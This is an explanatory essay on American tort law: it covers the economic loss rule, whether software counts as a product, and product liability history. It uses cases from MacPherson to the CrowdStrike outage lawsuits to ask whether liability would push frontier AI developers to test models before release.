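# Weak liability for software and what it predicted about tort pressure on AI developers

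## How could the threat of lawsuits make a company test before release?

Tort law lets people sue for money when they have suffered a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist commits a tort, and a bottler may commit one if a bottle bursts in a waitress's hand. In the United States, judges in each state have developed most of this law case by case, and legislatures sometimes change it by statute. Tort law compensates people for injuries, but lawyers and economists also expect it to prevent some of them, because a company that foresees paying for the harm its products do has a reason to look for faults before it sells them.

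Software makers have mostly escaped this pressure. For more than forty years, American courts have rarely made them pay for harm caused by faulty code. Lawyers usually give four reasons: the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence and product liability claims over purely financial loss; the view that software is a service, not a product; licence terms that disclaim responsibility; and Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of content that others supply. In early 2023 that record became relevant to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anyone forecasting whether fear of lawsuits would push them to test their models for danger before release needed to know how that fear could change a company's behaviour and how it had affected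 makers of cars, bottles and power tools.

### Contract, tort and fault

A contract creates duties between the people who agree to it, on terms they can negotiate, while tort duties come from the law itself and also protect strangers. Suppose a shop sells a painter a ladder. If the ladder arrives a month late, the painter's complaint is about the contract. If a rung snaps and the painter falls on a passer-by, the passer-by has no contract with either of them and must rely on tort. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes the default rule in American states: everyone must take reasonable care not to injure people whom their activity foreseeably puts at risk, or damage those people's property. This obligation is called a duty of care, and a claim for carelessness fails without one. Duties about other kinds of harm, such as emotional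 distress, are narrower.

A person injured by someone's carelessness can sue for negligence, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. Courts decide what was reasonable from earlier cases and expert opinion, and they treat a breach of a safety statute, or of an industry's usual safety practice, as strong evidence of fault. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. For example, someone who stores explosives in a town is liable for the damage from an explosion even if he took every precaution. Judges are slow to extend strict liability to new activities.

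Negligence and strict liability can both give a company a reason to test. Under negligence, skipping an obvious test may itself be the fault, and a good test record helps the defence. Under strict liability, a good test record is no defence, but testing still saves money if it prevents injuries for which the company would have to pay. Negligence can also discourage testing, because a result that shows a danger can become the plaintiff's best evidence, so a company may prefer not to look, or not to write down what it saw. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this worry about AI developers. Jones and Hunziker (1994), in *Overview and Perspectives*, the introduction to a National Academy of Engineering volume, report a similar problem among car engineers, who felt constrained about discussing even safety improvements because a lawyer could present the new design as an admission that the old one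 was bad.

Product liability, the rules that make sellers answer for injuries from defective products, mixes the two standards. Its main categories of defect come from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow it but are not bound by it. A product has a manufacturing defect when the individual unit departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the maker's failure to use one leaves the product not reasonably safe. Warning defects apply the same idea to missing or inadequate instructions.

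The category of defect determines what a victim has to prove. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law textbook, describes a Texas case in which a builder lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup. He blamed a rear axle assembly that came apart, and Ford replied that the crash had broken it. A jury awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Without that question, the jurors might have been objecting to the truck's design, and a design claim requires proof that a safer alternative existed. The distinction also affects testing, because sampling trucks off the production line will catch a bad bolt but won't reveal an axle design that is dangerous in every truck.

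Product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. Sharkey (2024) reports in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most courts now judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits, and a warning by whether it was reasonable. Liability without fault now applies mainly to manufacturing defects.

### From a Buick wheel to strict liability

In the nineteenth century an injured person could usually sue only the firm that had sold him the product. New York's courts made exceptions for such things as mislabelled poison, and in 1916 the state's highest court extended them to cars. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer and was thrown out when the spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another firm and had not tested it. Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, held that the maker of a product that is dangerous if badly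 built owes a duty of care to the people it knows will use it, and that Buick could not market the car without "ordinary and simple tests" of its parts. The majority held Buick to this duty even though, as the dissenting judge pointed out, the supplier had delivered 80,000 wheels to Buick and none had previously proved to be of defective wood.

Gladys Escola, a California waitress, was holding a Coca-Cola bottle when it broke in her hand. She could not point to a specific careless act, but Gibson (1944), in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, let the jury infer one, partly from evidence about how the industry tested its glass. Every three hours the manufacturer took a sample from each mould, about one bottle in 600, and held it for a minute at 450 pounds per square inch, more than nine times the normal pressure. The bottler did not repeat the test on the used bottles it refilled. Gibson wrote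 that if hidden flaws developed in those bottles, the bottler had a duty to test them, or to stop re-using them if testing was impracticable.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted to drop the negligence requirement, since a manufacturer can anticipate such injuries and insure against them and the victim usually cannot. Nineteen years later he wrote for a unanimous court. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*, upheld a $65,000 verdict for a man struck on the forehead by a piece of wood that his home power tool had let go. Under the opinion, a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect then injures someone. The law imposed this liability, so the manufacturer could not limit it by contract, a point for which Traynor cited *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, a 1960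 New Jersey case about a car. The American Law Institute endorsed a similar rule in 1965, and according to CALI the vast majority of states adopted it. The treatment of software looks odd by comparison. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was no, unless it formed part of a physical product.

### The chain from harm to testing

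In deterrence theory, as the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* explains, a company that must pay damages equal to the harm its product causes gains by making the product safer. Sharkey adds that although the company becomes liable only after the product has hurt someone, it will test and add safeguards before launch if it anticipates that liability.

Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful AI model without checking carefully whether criminals could misuse it. Within months, somebody uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The threat of a lawsuit would have made the company test the model only if its managers had expected every step in a long sequence of events.

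Someone has to suffer harm that tort law covers, such as wrecked machines, and it is much harder to base a claim on a manipulated election. The victim then has to sue, and most people do not. Jones and Hunziker cite research from 1991 in which about one in ten accidentally injured people turned to the tort system. A victim of AI misuse may not even know whom to sue. If a thief steals someone's bank password with a model's help, the victim might never hear of the model.

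Next the claim has to survive a motion to dismiss, in which the defendant asks the judge to end the case before anyone gathers evidence, arguing that the law gives no remedy even if the alleged facts are true. The worm's victims would need to persuade the judge that a developer owes them a duty to guard against a stranger's crime. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would entertain such a suit, because warnings from AI experts and the companies themselves have made misuse foreseeable. But they also note that some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because judges thought such suits socially undesirable. Several of the barriers in software cases are also questions of law that a judge can settle at this stage.

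If the claim survives, the victims must prove fault or a defect and trace the damage to something the developer did, through the criminal and perhaps through another firm that adapted the model. The developer must then pay, which may take years, sometimes decades. No company can pay more than it has, so the prospect of damages gives it no added reason for caution about losses beyond its own worth.

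Finally, for testing to be worthwhile, it must lower the company's expected payments and legal bills by more than it costs. Each step towards a payment can happen only if the earlier ones did, so the probabilities multiply, and if any of them is near zero, the expected payment is too. Even with perfect proof of carelessness, a victim wins nothing if the court recognises no duty, and is unlikely to win if nobody can trace the harm to its source.

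### Pressure without a verdict

A lawsuit can burden a company long before a jury decides it. The vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement, and a company that has lost its motion to dismiss may pay to avoid the expense and risk of going on. According to Jones and Hunziker, an engineer in the small-aircraft industry described cases in which litigation paperwork took up 20 percent of engineering staff time. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) report in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that the two sides together spend, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar that reaches the victim of a product accident.

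Lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup show how large this pressure can get. *How Should AI Liability Work?*, a Hyperdimensional essay by Dean Ball, a critic of expanded liability, puts the first jury award at $289 million, which later rulings cut to $21 million. Some 154,000 more suits cost the manufacturer and its parent company more than $10 billion in settlements and payouts, although the US Environmental Protection Agency had rated the chemical an unlikely carcinogen. Weak proof of causation therefore need not remove the pressure if enough claims get past the early stage, whereas a claim dismissed at the outset costs the company little more than legal fees.

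That kind of pressure may not lead to testing. If careful and careless companies face similar liability costs, one sensible response is to leave the market. Jones and Hunziker recount that DuPont decided to stop supplying materials to medical device makers unless it had a part in the design, because it risked litigation over products that contained only a few cents' worth of its material.

The evidence that product liability makes ordinary goods safer is weak. Polinsky and Shavell write that it brought no measurable gain in safety for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied. They argue that lawsuits add little because customers already avoid goods with a bad reputation and regulators already set standards for products such as drugs and cars. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998), a law review article that the research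 organisation RAND reprinted, called the American system "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism".

I would not apply that finding to AI unchanged. The worm's victims may not be the developer's customers, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures strangers, who cannot punish it by buying elsewhere. AI was also less regulated. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues saw little if any regulation covering frontier AI development in the United States.

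### What counts as testing, and how to forecast it

Pre-release testing means planned, repeated checks of a system for dangerous behaviour or abilities before the company makes it available. The glass manufacturer in *Escola* tested its bottles this way, on a fixed schedule and at a fixed pressure, whether or not anyone had complained. One of the bottler's drivers testified that he had seen other bottles explode. A company that waited for reports like his before changing its bottles would be fixing faults after complaints, as a software maker does when it ships a program and sends out corrections later.

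For a frontier developer, testing before release would mean running a set of trials on each new model, for instance to see whether it helps people write computer worms, early enough for a bad result to delay the release. An employee trying out a chatbot for an afternoon does not count, and neither does correcting the model after newspapers have reported a dangerous answer. Monitoring a product after sale is also valuable, and Sharkey argues that AI developers should not be able to test beforehand and then forget about risks that emerge in use. But a company may correct problems quickly while checking very little in advance.

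Forecasting whether lawsuits would lead to such testing requires two more terms. A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, and that set is the reference class. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether tomorrow's 8.10 train will be late. It was late on ten of the last fifty weekdays, so the base rate is 20 percent. If snow is forecast, she might look only at the four snowy mornings, when the train was late three times, which gives a base rate of 75 percent. The snowy mornings are more like tomorrow, but a rate based on only four cases is less reliable.

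Frontier developers in early 2023 were hard to classify in the same way. A comparison with makers of cars and power tools suggested that courts would hold them responsible for skipping tests, as New York's courts had done with manufacturers since 1916, while a comparison with sellers of office and accounting programs suggested that most claims would fail early. AI models are software, which favours the second comparison. But a model that helps a criminal write a worm can damage the property of people who never agreed to its licence, whereas an accounting program that loses an invoice usually causes only financial loss, and only to its buyer.

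## Why can a business that loses money to faulty software rarely sue in tort?

Suppose a plumbing firm buys an accounting program, a bug in the program wipes out a month of invoices, and the firm never collects the money. The bug has injured nobody, and the firm's computers still work. Even if the firm proves that the programmers were careless, the economic loss rule will probably defeat a tort claim, because the firm has lost only money. The firm can still sue for breach of contract if the seller made a promise that covers the failure.

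In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth uses a toaster to illustrate the line between tort and contract. If it explodes, anyone it injures can sue the seller in tort, but if it merely won't toast, the buyer has to rely on contract law. Farnsworth, who drafted the American Law Institute's restatement of the law on economic harm, calls the rule the most important and most confusing recent development in American tort law. Fewer than thirty American cases used its name before 1985 and more than 5,000 have used it since, but judges do not all mean the same thing by it.

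Their reasons for the rule depend on whether the person who lost the money had a contract with the person who caused the loss.

### Losses between a buyer and a seller

In the leading case, which Geistfeld (2016) recounts in *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law*, a trucker named Seely bought a truck that bounced violently on the road, a fault known as "galloping". It crashed once, damaging only itself. Seely eventually returned it and sued the maker, White Motor, for the repair bill, the purchase price and his lost profits. Another trucker later bought the same truck, used it for different work and had no trouble.

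The trial court awarded Seely damages because White had broken an express warranty, a specific promise about the truck. On appeal, Justice Traynor, who two years earlier had made manufacturers strictly liable for injuries, wrote in 1965 that strict liability in tort did not cover losses like Seely's. Because a manufacturer cannot disclaim strict liability, White would have had to compensate every trucker whose business its trucks did not suit, exposing it to "damages of unknown and unlimited scope". Seely could have shopped around for a truck that met his needs, or insisted on a promise that this one would, but Traynor thought it unfair to leave buyers to bargain over the risk of injury. According to Farnsworth, every state has since accepted the principle that strict liability does not cover such business losses.

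The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in 1986 in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval*. Defective turbines had forced several ships to run at reduced capacity, and the plaintiffs sued for repair costs and lost profits. The Court treated a product's failure to work properly as a matter for warranty law and noted that commercial users can insure against such losses. It worried that contract law would otherwise "drown in a sea of tort". State courts did not have to follow the decision because it applied federal maritime law, but most state appeals courts that have since considered the question have adopted its reasoning.

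Farnsworth defends this part of the rule. Financial losses usually come out of a transaction, so the victim, unlike a pedestrian hit by a car, could consider the risk beforehand. The buyer might negotiate a stronger promise, buy insurance or investigate the seller. Tort claims would also let people escape the terms they had agreed to. In one of his examples, a seller carelessly but honestly assures a house buyer that the septic system works, and it doesn't. If the contract allowed only a short time to complain and the buyer missed the deadline, allowing a negligence suit over the same assurance would make the deadline pointless.

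The same reasoning applies to the plumbing firm, which could in principle have kept its own backups or paid more for a program whose seller promised to cover any data loss.

### Losses to strangers

The argument about bargaining does not apply to people who never dealt with the defendant. Courts usually reject their claims too, because they fear that liability would otherwise have no limit.

In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock company carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller while working for the ship's owner. The firm that had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repairs, and the US Supreme Court refused to make the dry dock pay for that loss. Farnsworth gives the example of a trucker who destroys a low bridge by trying to drive under it. The bridge's owner can sue him, but a restaurant on the far side that loses its customers generally cannot, and neither can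 the other businesses along the road.

Physical damage is usually limited, but financial loss can spread from one firm to the next. A supplier who fails to deliver goods may foreseeably cost the wholesaler money, then the retailer, then the retailer's customers. Farnsworth doubts that allowing lawsuits over all these losses would improve safety enough to justify their cost, and he thinks the prospect of them could drive firms out of useful activities. A restaurant that loses business could have bought business-interruption insurance. Some economists add that its rivals gain the customers it loses, so society loses little, although Farnsworth notes that courts have not relied on this argument.

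### Why the rule hits software hardest

Careless work at a car factory is likely to injure someone eventually, while careless work at a payroll software company means that people get paid late. Freestanding software, meaning software that is not part of a machine able to cause physical harm, can crash computers, expose private data or delete records, and these usually count as financial losses. A rule that limits tort claims for purely financial loss therefore covers only a fraction of the claims against carmakers but nearly everything that can go wrong with an office program.

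*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025), a student article in the *New York University Law Review*, describes the result as near-immunity. Courts tell a customer who sues in tort that it should have bargained for a remedy, and they tell a plaintiff with no contract that allowing such claims would create endless liability, so the developer may owe nothing in tort to either. Courts have let claims go ahead when faulty code injured somebody, but those cases mostly involved embedded software, which controls a physical device such as a truck or a heart monitor.

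In *Hou-Tex v. Landmark Graphics* (2000), an oil driller blamed a bug in mapping software for a dry well, and a Texas appeals court held that the economic loss rule barred its negligence claim. The dry well cost the driller money, but it injured nobody and destroyed nothing the driller owned.

### Ways round the rule

A victim can recover if the defect damaged property other than the product itself. If faulty code made a boiler overheat and burn down a warehouse, the warehouse's owner could sue. Erased data is a harder case, because tort law's usual definition of physical harm covers land and tangible things. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software* describes disputes in which insurance cover depended on whether a computer failure had damaged tangible property or only caused financial loss, and courts disagreed on the answer.

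This uncertainty would matter to victims of the AI-built computer worm that van der Merwe and colleagues imagine, unless the worm physically damaged their machines. In 2017, Russian-sponsored hackers hid the NotPetya malware in a Ukrainian company's accounting software. It caused roughly $10 billion in losses, largely by shutting down computers and interrupting business. A court might class most of the losses from a similar attack as economic, even though the victims had never agreed to anyone's licence.

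Fraud also falls outside the rule. Farnsworth explains that people expect honest mistakes in business and can bargain over who bears the cost, but they do not normally bargain over the chance that the other side is lying. A software company that promised tests it knew it was not running could face a fraud claim, but the customer would have to prove that the company knew, not just that it was careless.

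Clients can also sue professionals such as lawyers and accountants whose carelessness costs them money. Farnsworth defines a profession by formal training and a licence, its own code of conduct, and work that calls for complex judgement. Programmers make complex judgements, but in the United States they need no licence to write software. According to FindLaw, early decisions found that software suppliers owed no professional duty, but in *Diversified Graphics v. Groves* (1989) a federal appeals court let a jury decide whether a data services provider had shown the skill and care required of it.

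The rule's scope also varies from state to state. In 2013 Florida's highest court confined it to product liability. Geistfeld reports that most courts apply it only where the parties had a contract or could have made one, while a minority of courts state a broad rule against recovering any purely financial loss in tort. Musser reads the restatement as a general rule that nobody has a duty to avoid causing financial loss by accident. Farnsworth, who drafted the restatement, says this is not quite right. In his view, a plaintiff has to show a particular ground for the duty, but a judge facing a new kind of case should start from "agnosticism", with no presumption against liability. A claim against an AI developer would often be a new kind of case, so the choice between these two readings could decide whether it survived.

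Whether the economic loss rule blocks a negligence claim can depend on the state. In 2014, a judge ruled on a motion to dismiss a nationwide class action brought by customers of the retailer Target whose data had been stolen. Musser recounts that the judge reviewed the law of eleven states and concluded that in six of them the rule did not bar the negligence claims on their face, which meant only that those claims could continue. The ruling is indirect evidence about code, since Target is not a software maker. But a developer with customers in every state cannot count on the rule to end every claim at the outset.

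### The CrowdStrike outage

The most expensive recent test of the rule began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company in Austin, Texas, sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon program. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, disrupting airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Musser estimates the total losses at about $10 billion.

Musser writes that CrowdStrike's update appears to have been "rushed and untested". He quotes security experts Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, who argued that the error would not have been a major failure if CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone. CrowdStrike's shareholders later cited former employees who said the company had "no test plans and no quality assurance team". No court has ruled on whether those accounts are true.

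Delta Air Lines suffered more than most. It cancelled 7,000 flights, which delayed about 1.3 million customers, and says it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing computer systems and said the airline had refused their help. Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, claiming more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses.

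Delta signed a contract with CrowdStrike in June 2022. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that, according to CrowdStrike, the contract limited what either company could owe the other and excluded indirect and consequential damages, which would most naturally include fares lost after a computer crash. This gave Delta good reason to look for claims in tort and CrowdStrike good reason to invoke the economic loss rule.

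On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe largely accepted CrowdStrike's view of the rule. Delta argued that applying it would defeat what the two companies had intended, but Ellerbe replied that both were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could clearly have agreed to avoid the rule. She also narrowed Delta's fraud claims, rejecting any claim that misrepresentations before 30 June 2022 had tricked it into signing. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

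But she let Delta pursue gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's explanation that this claim survived because Delta had alleged a "confidential relationship" between the companies. Some courts treat such a relationship as an exception to the economic loss rule. She also allowed a claim for computer trespass. Delta says it had chosen not to receive automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one, and Ellerbe found that Delta had sufficiently alleged a knowing intrusion. The economic loss rule limits claims for carelessness rather than for knowing intrusions.

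News organisations disagreed about who had won. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while Transportation Today reported in its headline that the judge had dismantled most of it. Delta did keep two serious claims, but CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that the contract would cap whatever remained "in the single-digit-millions of dollars", which would be less than 2 percent of the loss Delta alleges. Surviving dismissal in Georgia is also weak evidence that a claim will succeed at trial, because the state's test is unusually lenient and lets a judge end a case only if it is certain that no claim could succeed.

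Two other groups sued CrowdStrike over the outage in federal court in Texas, and both lost at an early stage. Airline passengers, like the restaurant beyond the broken bridge, had no contract with the company they blamed. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their suit in June 2025 on a different ground. He held that the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal statute, overrode their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. The passengers appealed.

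The shareholders alleged that CrowdStrike had hidden its poor testing from them. The company's share price fell 32 percent in the eleven days after the outage, cutting its market value by $25 billion. Pitman dismissed their case too. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reported in January that he found two questionable statements about meeting federal security requirements but no strong sign that anyone had intended to defraud investors. He let the shareholders try to amend their complaint.

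By January 2026 Delta's case had reached the exchange of evidence, so its lawyers could demand records of what CrowdStrike had checked before it sent out the update. For anyone interested in testing, those records may matter more than any money Delta eventually recovers. Pitman had ended the passengers' and shareholders' suits without a trial on those checks.

### MOVEit

Progress Software faces similar lawsuits over MOVEit, its file-transfer program. In 2023 hackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit and stole personal data from many of the organisations that used it. The lawsuits went before a single federal judge. According to MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025), on 31 July 2025 the judge allowed negligence and breach of contract claims to proceed but dismissed some claims under state consumer protection and other statutes.

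Musser's "near-immunity" may therefore be too strong a term for the largest incidents. Courts let both Delta and the MOVEit plaintiffs proceed with a form of negligence claim against a software maker. But neither ruling awarded damages, and few businesses that lose money to a bug have Delta's resources or can sue alongside thousands of other victims. The plumbing firm with the missing invoices would probably not find a lawyer willing to argue that an exception applies.

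### Should the rule apply to software?

The case for the rule is in one respect stronger for software than for most products, because a faulty update can reach millions of computers in an afternoon, while a faulty truck affects one owner at a time. If CrowdStrike had owed damages to everyone who lost money on 19 July 2024, the claimants would have included airport cafés and hotels as well as airlines. Musser accepts that some errors are inevitable because developers cannot test every combination of machines and settings, and he worries that a single mistake could bring "crushing liability". This would be a particular problem for open source developers, who give their software away for anyone to use.

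The parties' ability to bargain is a weaker reason. It fits Delta and CrowdStrike, two large companies with lawyers, much better than it fits the plumbing firm, which probably clicked to accept a standard licence that it had no chance to change. Musser points out that courts routinely enforce such terms and that very few vendors promise anything about the security or usability of their code. People whose records leak from a company's file-transfer program have usually never heard of the program's maker and cannot bargain with it.

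Farnsworth would bar negligence claims over the making or performance of a contract, but he does not defend a broader rule. He would decide unfamiliar cases on their merits, by asking whether the parties could have settled the matter between themselves and how far the losses might spread. He rejects the idea that money is always less important than physical safety, citing the victims of the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

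Geistfeld agrees that disappointed buyers should rely on their contracts, but he thinks *East River* went too far in treating every purely financial loss alike. Some people spend money because a defect threatens to injure them, for example on medical checks after exposure to something that may cause cancer. He thinks tort law should cover that spending, because consumers are no better at bargaining over the danger before an injury than after one. He finds that a strong majority of courts already allow such claims for medical monitoring and asbestos removal. On that reasoning, a hospital that replaced faulty heart-monitor software before it harmed a patient could sue for the replacement costs.

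Sharkey, in work that Musser cites, approaches the rule by looking for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the loss at the least expense. On the experts' account of the outage, that was CrowdStrike, which could have sent the update to 1 percent of users first at very little cost. Delta could have kept better backup systems, but it could not have tested an update it did not know was coming.

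Musser proposes limiting who can sue rather than which losses count. He would treat software development as a profession and let customers with a contract, or something close to one, sue for malpractice, while strangers would still have no claim for financial loss. Delta could then argue that CrowdStrike had fallen below the standards of competent developers, but the passengers could not. Farnsworth notes that courts rarely let professionals disclaim their duty of care to clients, so a licence that capped CrowdStrike's liability in the low millions might no longer protect it. A company without that protection would have far more reason to pay for a staged release. Victims outside the contract, including most people a misused AI model might harm, would be no better off.

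## Is software a product or a service, and why does the answer matter?

The economic loss rule does not protect a software company whose code has injured somebody. The company then usually argues that product liability covers only products and that it sold a service.

Suppose a hiking app shows a path where there is a cliff edge, and a hiker follows it and falls. If the app is a service, she has to sue for negligence, so she must show that the company owed her a duty of care and that a reasonable company would have caught the error. To do that, she has to find out how its staff collected and checked their maps. If the app is a product, she can also claim strict liability, which depends on whether the app was defective, however careful the staff were.

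Classifying the app as a product would help her in other ways too. Under *Greenman*, no contract can limit strict liability for injuries, so the licence she accepted when she downloaded the app should not block her claim. She could also sue a shop that sold her the app, even if the shop had no way of knowing about the error.

These advantages have shrunk because the usual risk-benefit test for a design comes close to asking whether the designer was reasonable. They remain larger in California and Florida, where families have brought several of the leading lawsuits over chatbots. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a design caused her injury, the manufacturer can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A company that had never tested its design would find that hard. Florida's highest court ruled in 2015 that a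 jury may consider whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

### Two definitions

The American Law Institute put strict liability into section 402A of its second restatement of tort law in 1965 without defining the word "product". Its examples were physical things such as a car, a water heater and a chair. Bexis, a defence lawyer who blogs under that name at Drug and Device Law, points out that the institute also used the word "chattels" in its comments, a legal term for movable physical objects.

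Section 19 of the institute's third restatement, published in 1998, defines products mainly as "tangible personal property" that a business distributes for people to use or consume. Land, electricity and some other things also qualify if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible goods. Services do not qualify, even if a business sells them.

A lawyer can use this wording to argue that software is a product or that it isn't. A downloaded program is intangible, but so is electricity, and companies sell both in a standard form to anyone who pays. The institute approved of decisions that refused strict liability when the plaintiff complained about information rather than the object that carried it. For software, its notes suggested that courts might borrow an answer from sales law, where judges often treated mass-market programs as goods and custom programs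 as services.

### Charts, mushrooms and a risk score

The cases lawyers cite most often on this question began with paper charts. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. Its pilots had a chart published by Jeppesen that showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, though one covered fifteen miles and the other three. All the figures were correct, but in 1981 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the chart was defective, because pilots rely on the drawings as well as the numbers.

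Two years later, in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen*, another appeals court considered a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia. Jeppesen argued that it had provided a service, but the court treated the chart as a product because Jeppesen had mass-produced it and sold it to the public. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the government had designed a faulty landing procedure and Jeppesen had copied it accurately. The court still allowed strict liability, and observed that Jeppesen could have detected the error and asked for a correction. That rule gives publishers good reason to check their charts before selling them.

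In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters sued the publisher of a reference book they had relied on to tell them what was safe to eat. Both had become critically ill and needed liver transplants. They compared the book to Jeppesen's charts, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against them. It distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from the ideas in it, which are not. The judges wrote that product liability law "is geared to the tangible world", and they feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas.

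The judges distinguished the charts, which they called technical tools like a compass, from the mushroom book, which they said was more like a book on how to use a compass. They also suggested that software might belong with the charts if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it for. The case did not involve software, so this remark is not binding, but it gave plaintiffs something to cite. The mushroom hunters also lost their negligence claim, because the court found that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes. A victim whose claim falls outside product liability may therefore fail in negligence too.

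Later courts applied the same reasoning to video games. In 2002 a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed a mother's product liability claim over the game *Mortal Kombat*, which she said had inspired a player to stab her son. The judge reasoned that the harm came from the game's ideas. The hiking app is easier to compare with a Jeppesen chart, because the walker was following directions rather than absorbing an idea.

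*Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) involved something closer to modern AI. New Jersey's courts used a scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, to help decide whom to release before trial. A man released by a court was later accused of killing Christian Rodgers, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that had developed the tool. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, held that the tool was not a product because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and it was neither tangible nor similar to tangible property. The judges classed the tool's output as information and recommendations, and added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free speech problems.

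This second reason is hard to reconcile with the chart cases. Like a chart, a risk score is a technical tool that people use to make decisions, and an error in either can get somebody killed. The first reason is narrower and would not protect a company that sells access to its model. The panel also marked its opinion as non-precedential, so later courts did not have to follow it.

### A good but not a product

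The Third Circuit had treated software differently in a contract case, *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991). Advent, an English company, had agreed to let Unisys sell its document management software in the United States. After a dispute between the companies, the court had to decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code applied. The Code is a model law on commercial transactions that nearly every state has adopted, and its sales chapter covers "goods", defined as things movable at the time of sale.

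The court held that software is a good. It compared a program to music, which is not a good when an orchestra performs it but becomes one when recorded on a disc. It also thought that businesses would benefit from a uniform set of rules for software deals. Many courts have since agreed that software is a good, at least when it is ready-made.

A judge can, without contradiction, call the same program a good in a contract dispute and refuse to call it a product in a tort case, because the two labels have different consequences. Calling software a good determines which contract rules apply, including implied promises of quality that the seller can usually disclaim. Calling it a product would make the seller answerable to injured people whatever the contract says, including people who never agreed to one. Software companies have therefore benefited from sales law while avoiding the tort duties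 that makers of most other goods owe.

### Two surveys of the fifty states

Two surveys of state law reached noticeably different conclusions. Bexis went state by state, looking at how the legislature had defined "product", what the courts had said about intangible things and, where he found neither, what the restatements would imply. He concluded that the "overwhelming majority" of precedent denies product status to things that are neither tangible nor comparable to physical goods.

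Several state statutes define a product as something tangible. Arkansas uses the phrase "any tangible object", and Berbari and Laws, two lawyers in private practice, cite similar wording from Tennessee and Ohio. In 1989, a California appeals court described a product as a physical article that results from manufacturing, although the case concerned a hospital.

But Bexis also draws inferences where he lacks direct authority. He found nothing in Arizona law on whether electronic data can be a product, and inferred from the restatement that the answer "would seem to be 'no'". Most of his federal examples, apart from some maritime injury cases, concern stolen computer code, import controls and other subjects far from personal injury. Alabama's highest court considered a defective computer chip in a vehicle in 1992, but did not discuss whether the chip was a product.

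In *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, Lubin (2025) also surveyed all fifty states, reviewed the case law and found widespread inconsistency. Some states limit the word "product" to tangible things, some define it more broadly and others leave it undefined. Courts disagree especially about embedded software and programs that customers use over the internet. Lubin wants American law to catch up with the European Union, which decided in 2024 to define software and AI as products.

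The Drug and Device Law blog's survey supports the defence side, and Lubin's supports an argument for reform. Much of the difference between them comes from how they count states whose courts have never faced the question. Those courts have neither recognised software as a product nor refused to, so lawyers for companies and for victims can both fairly cite them.

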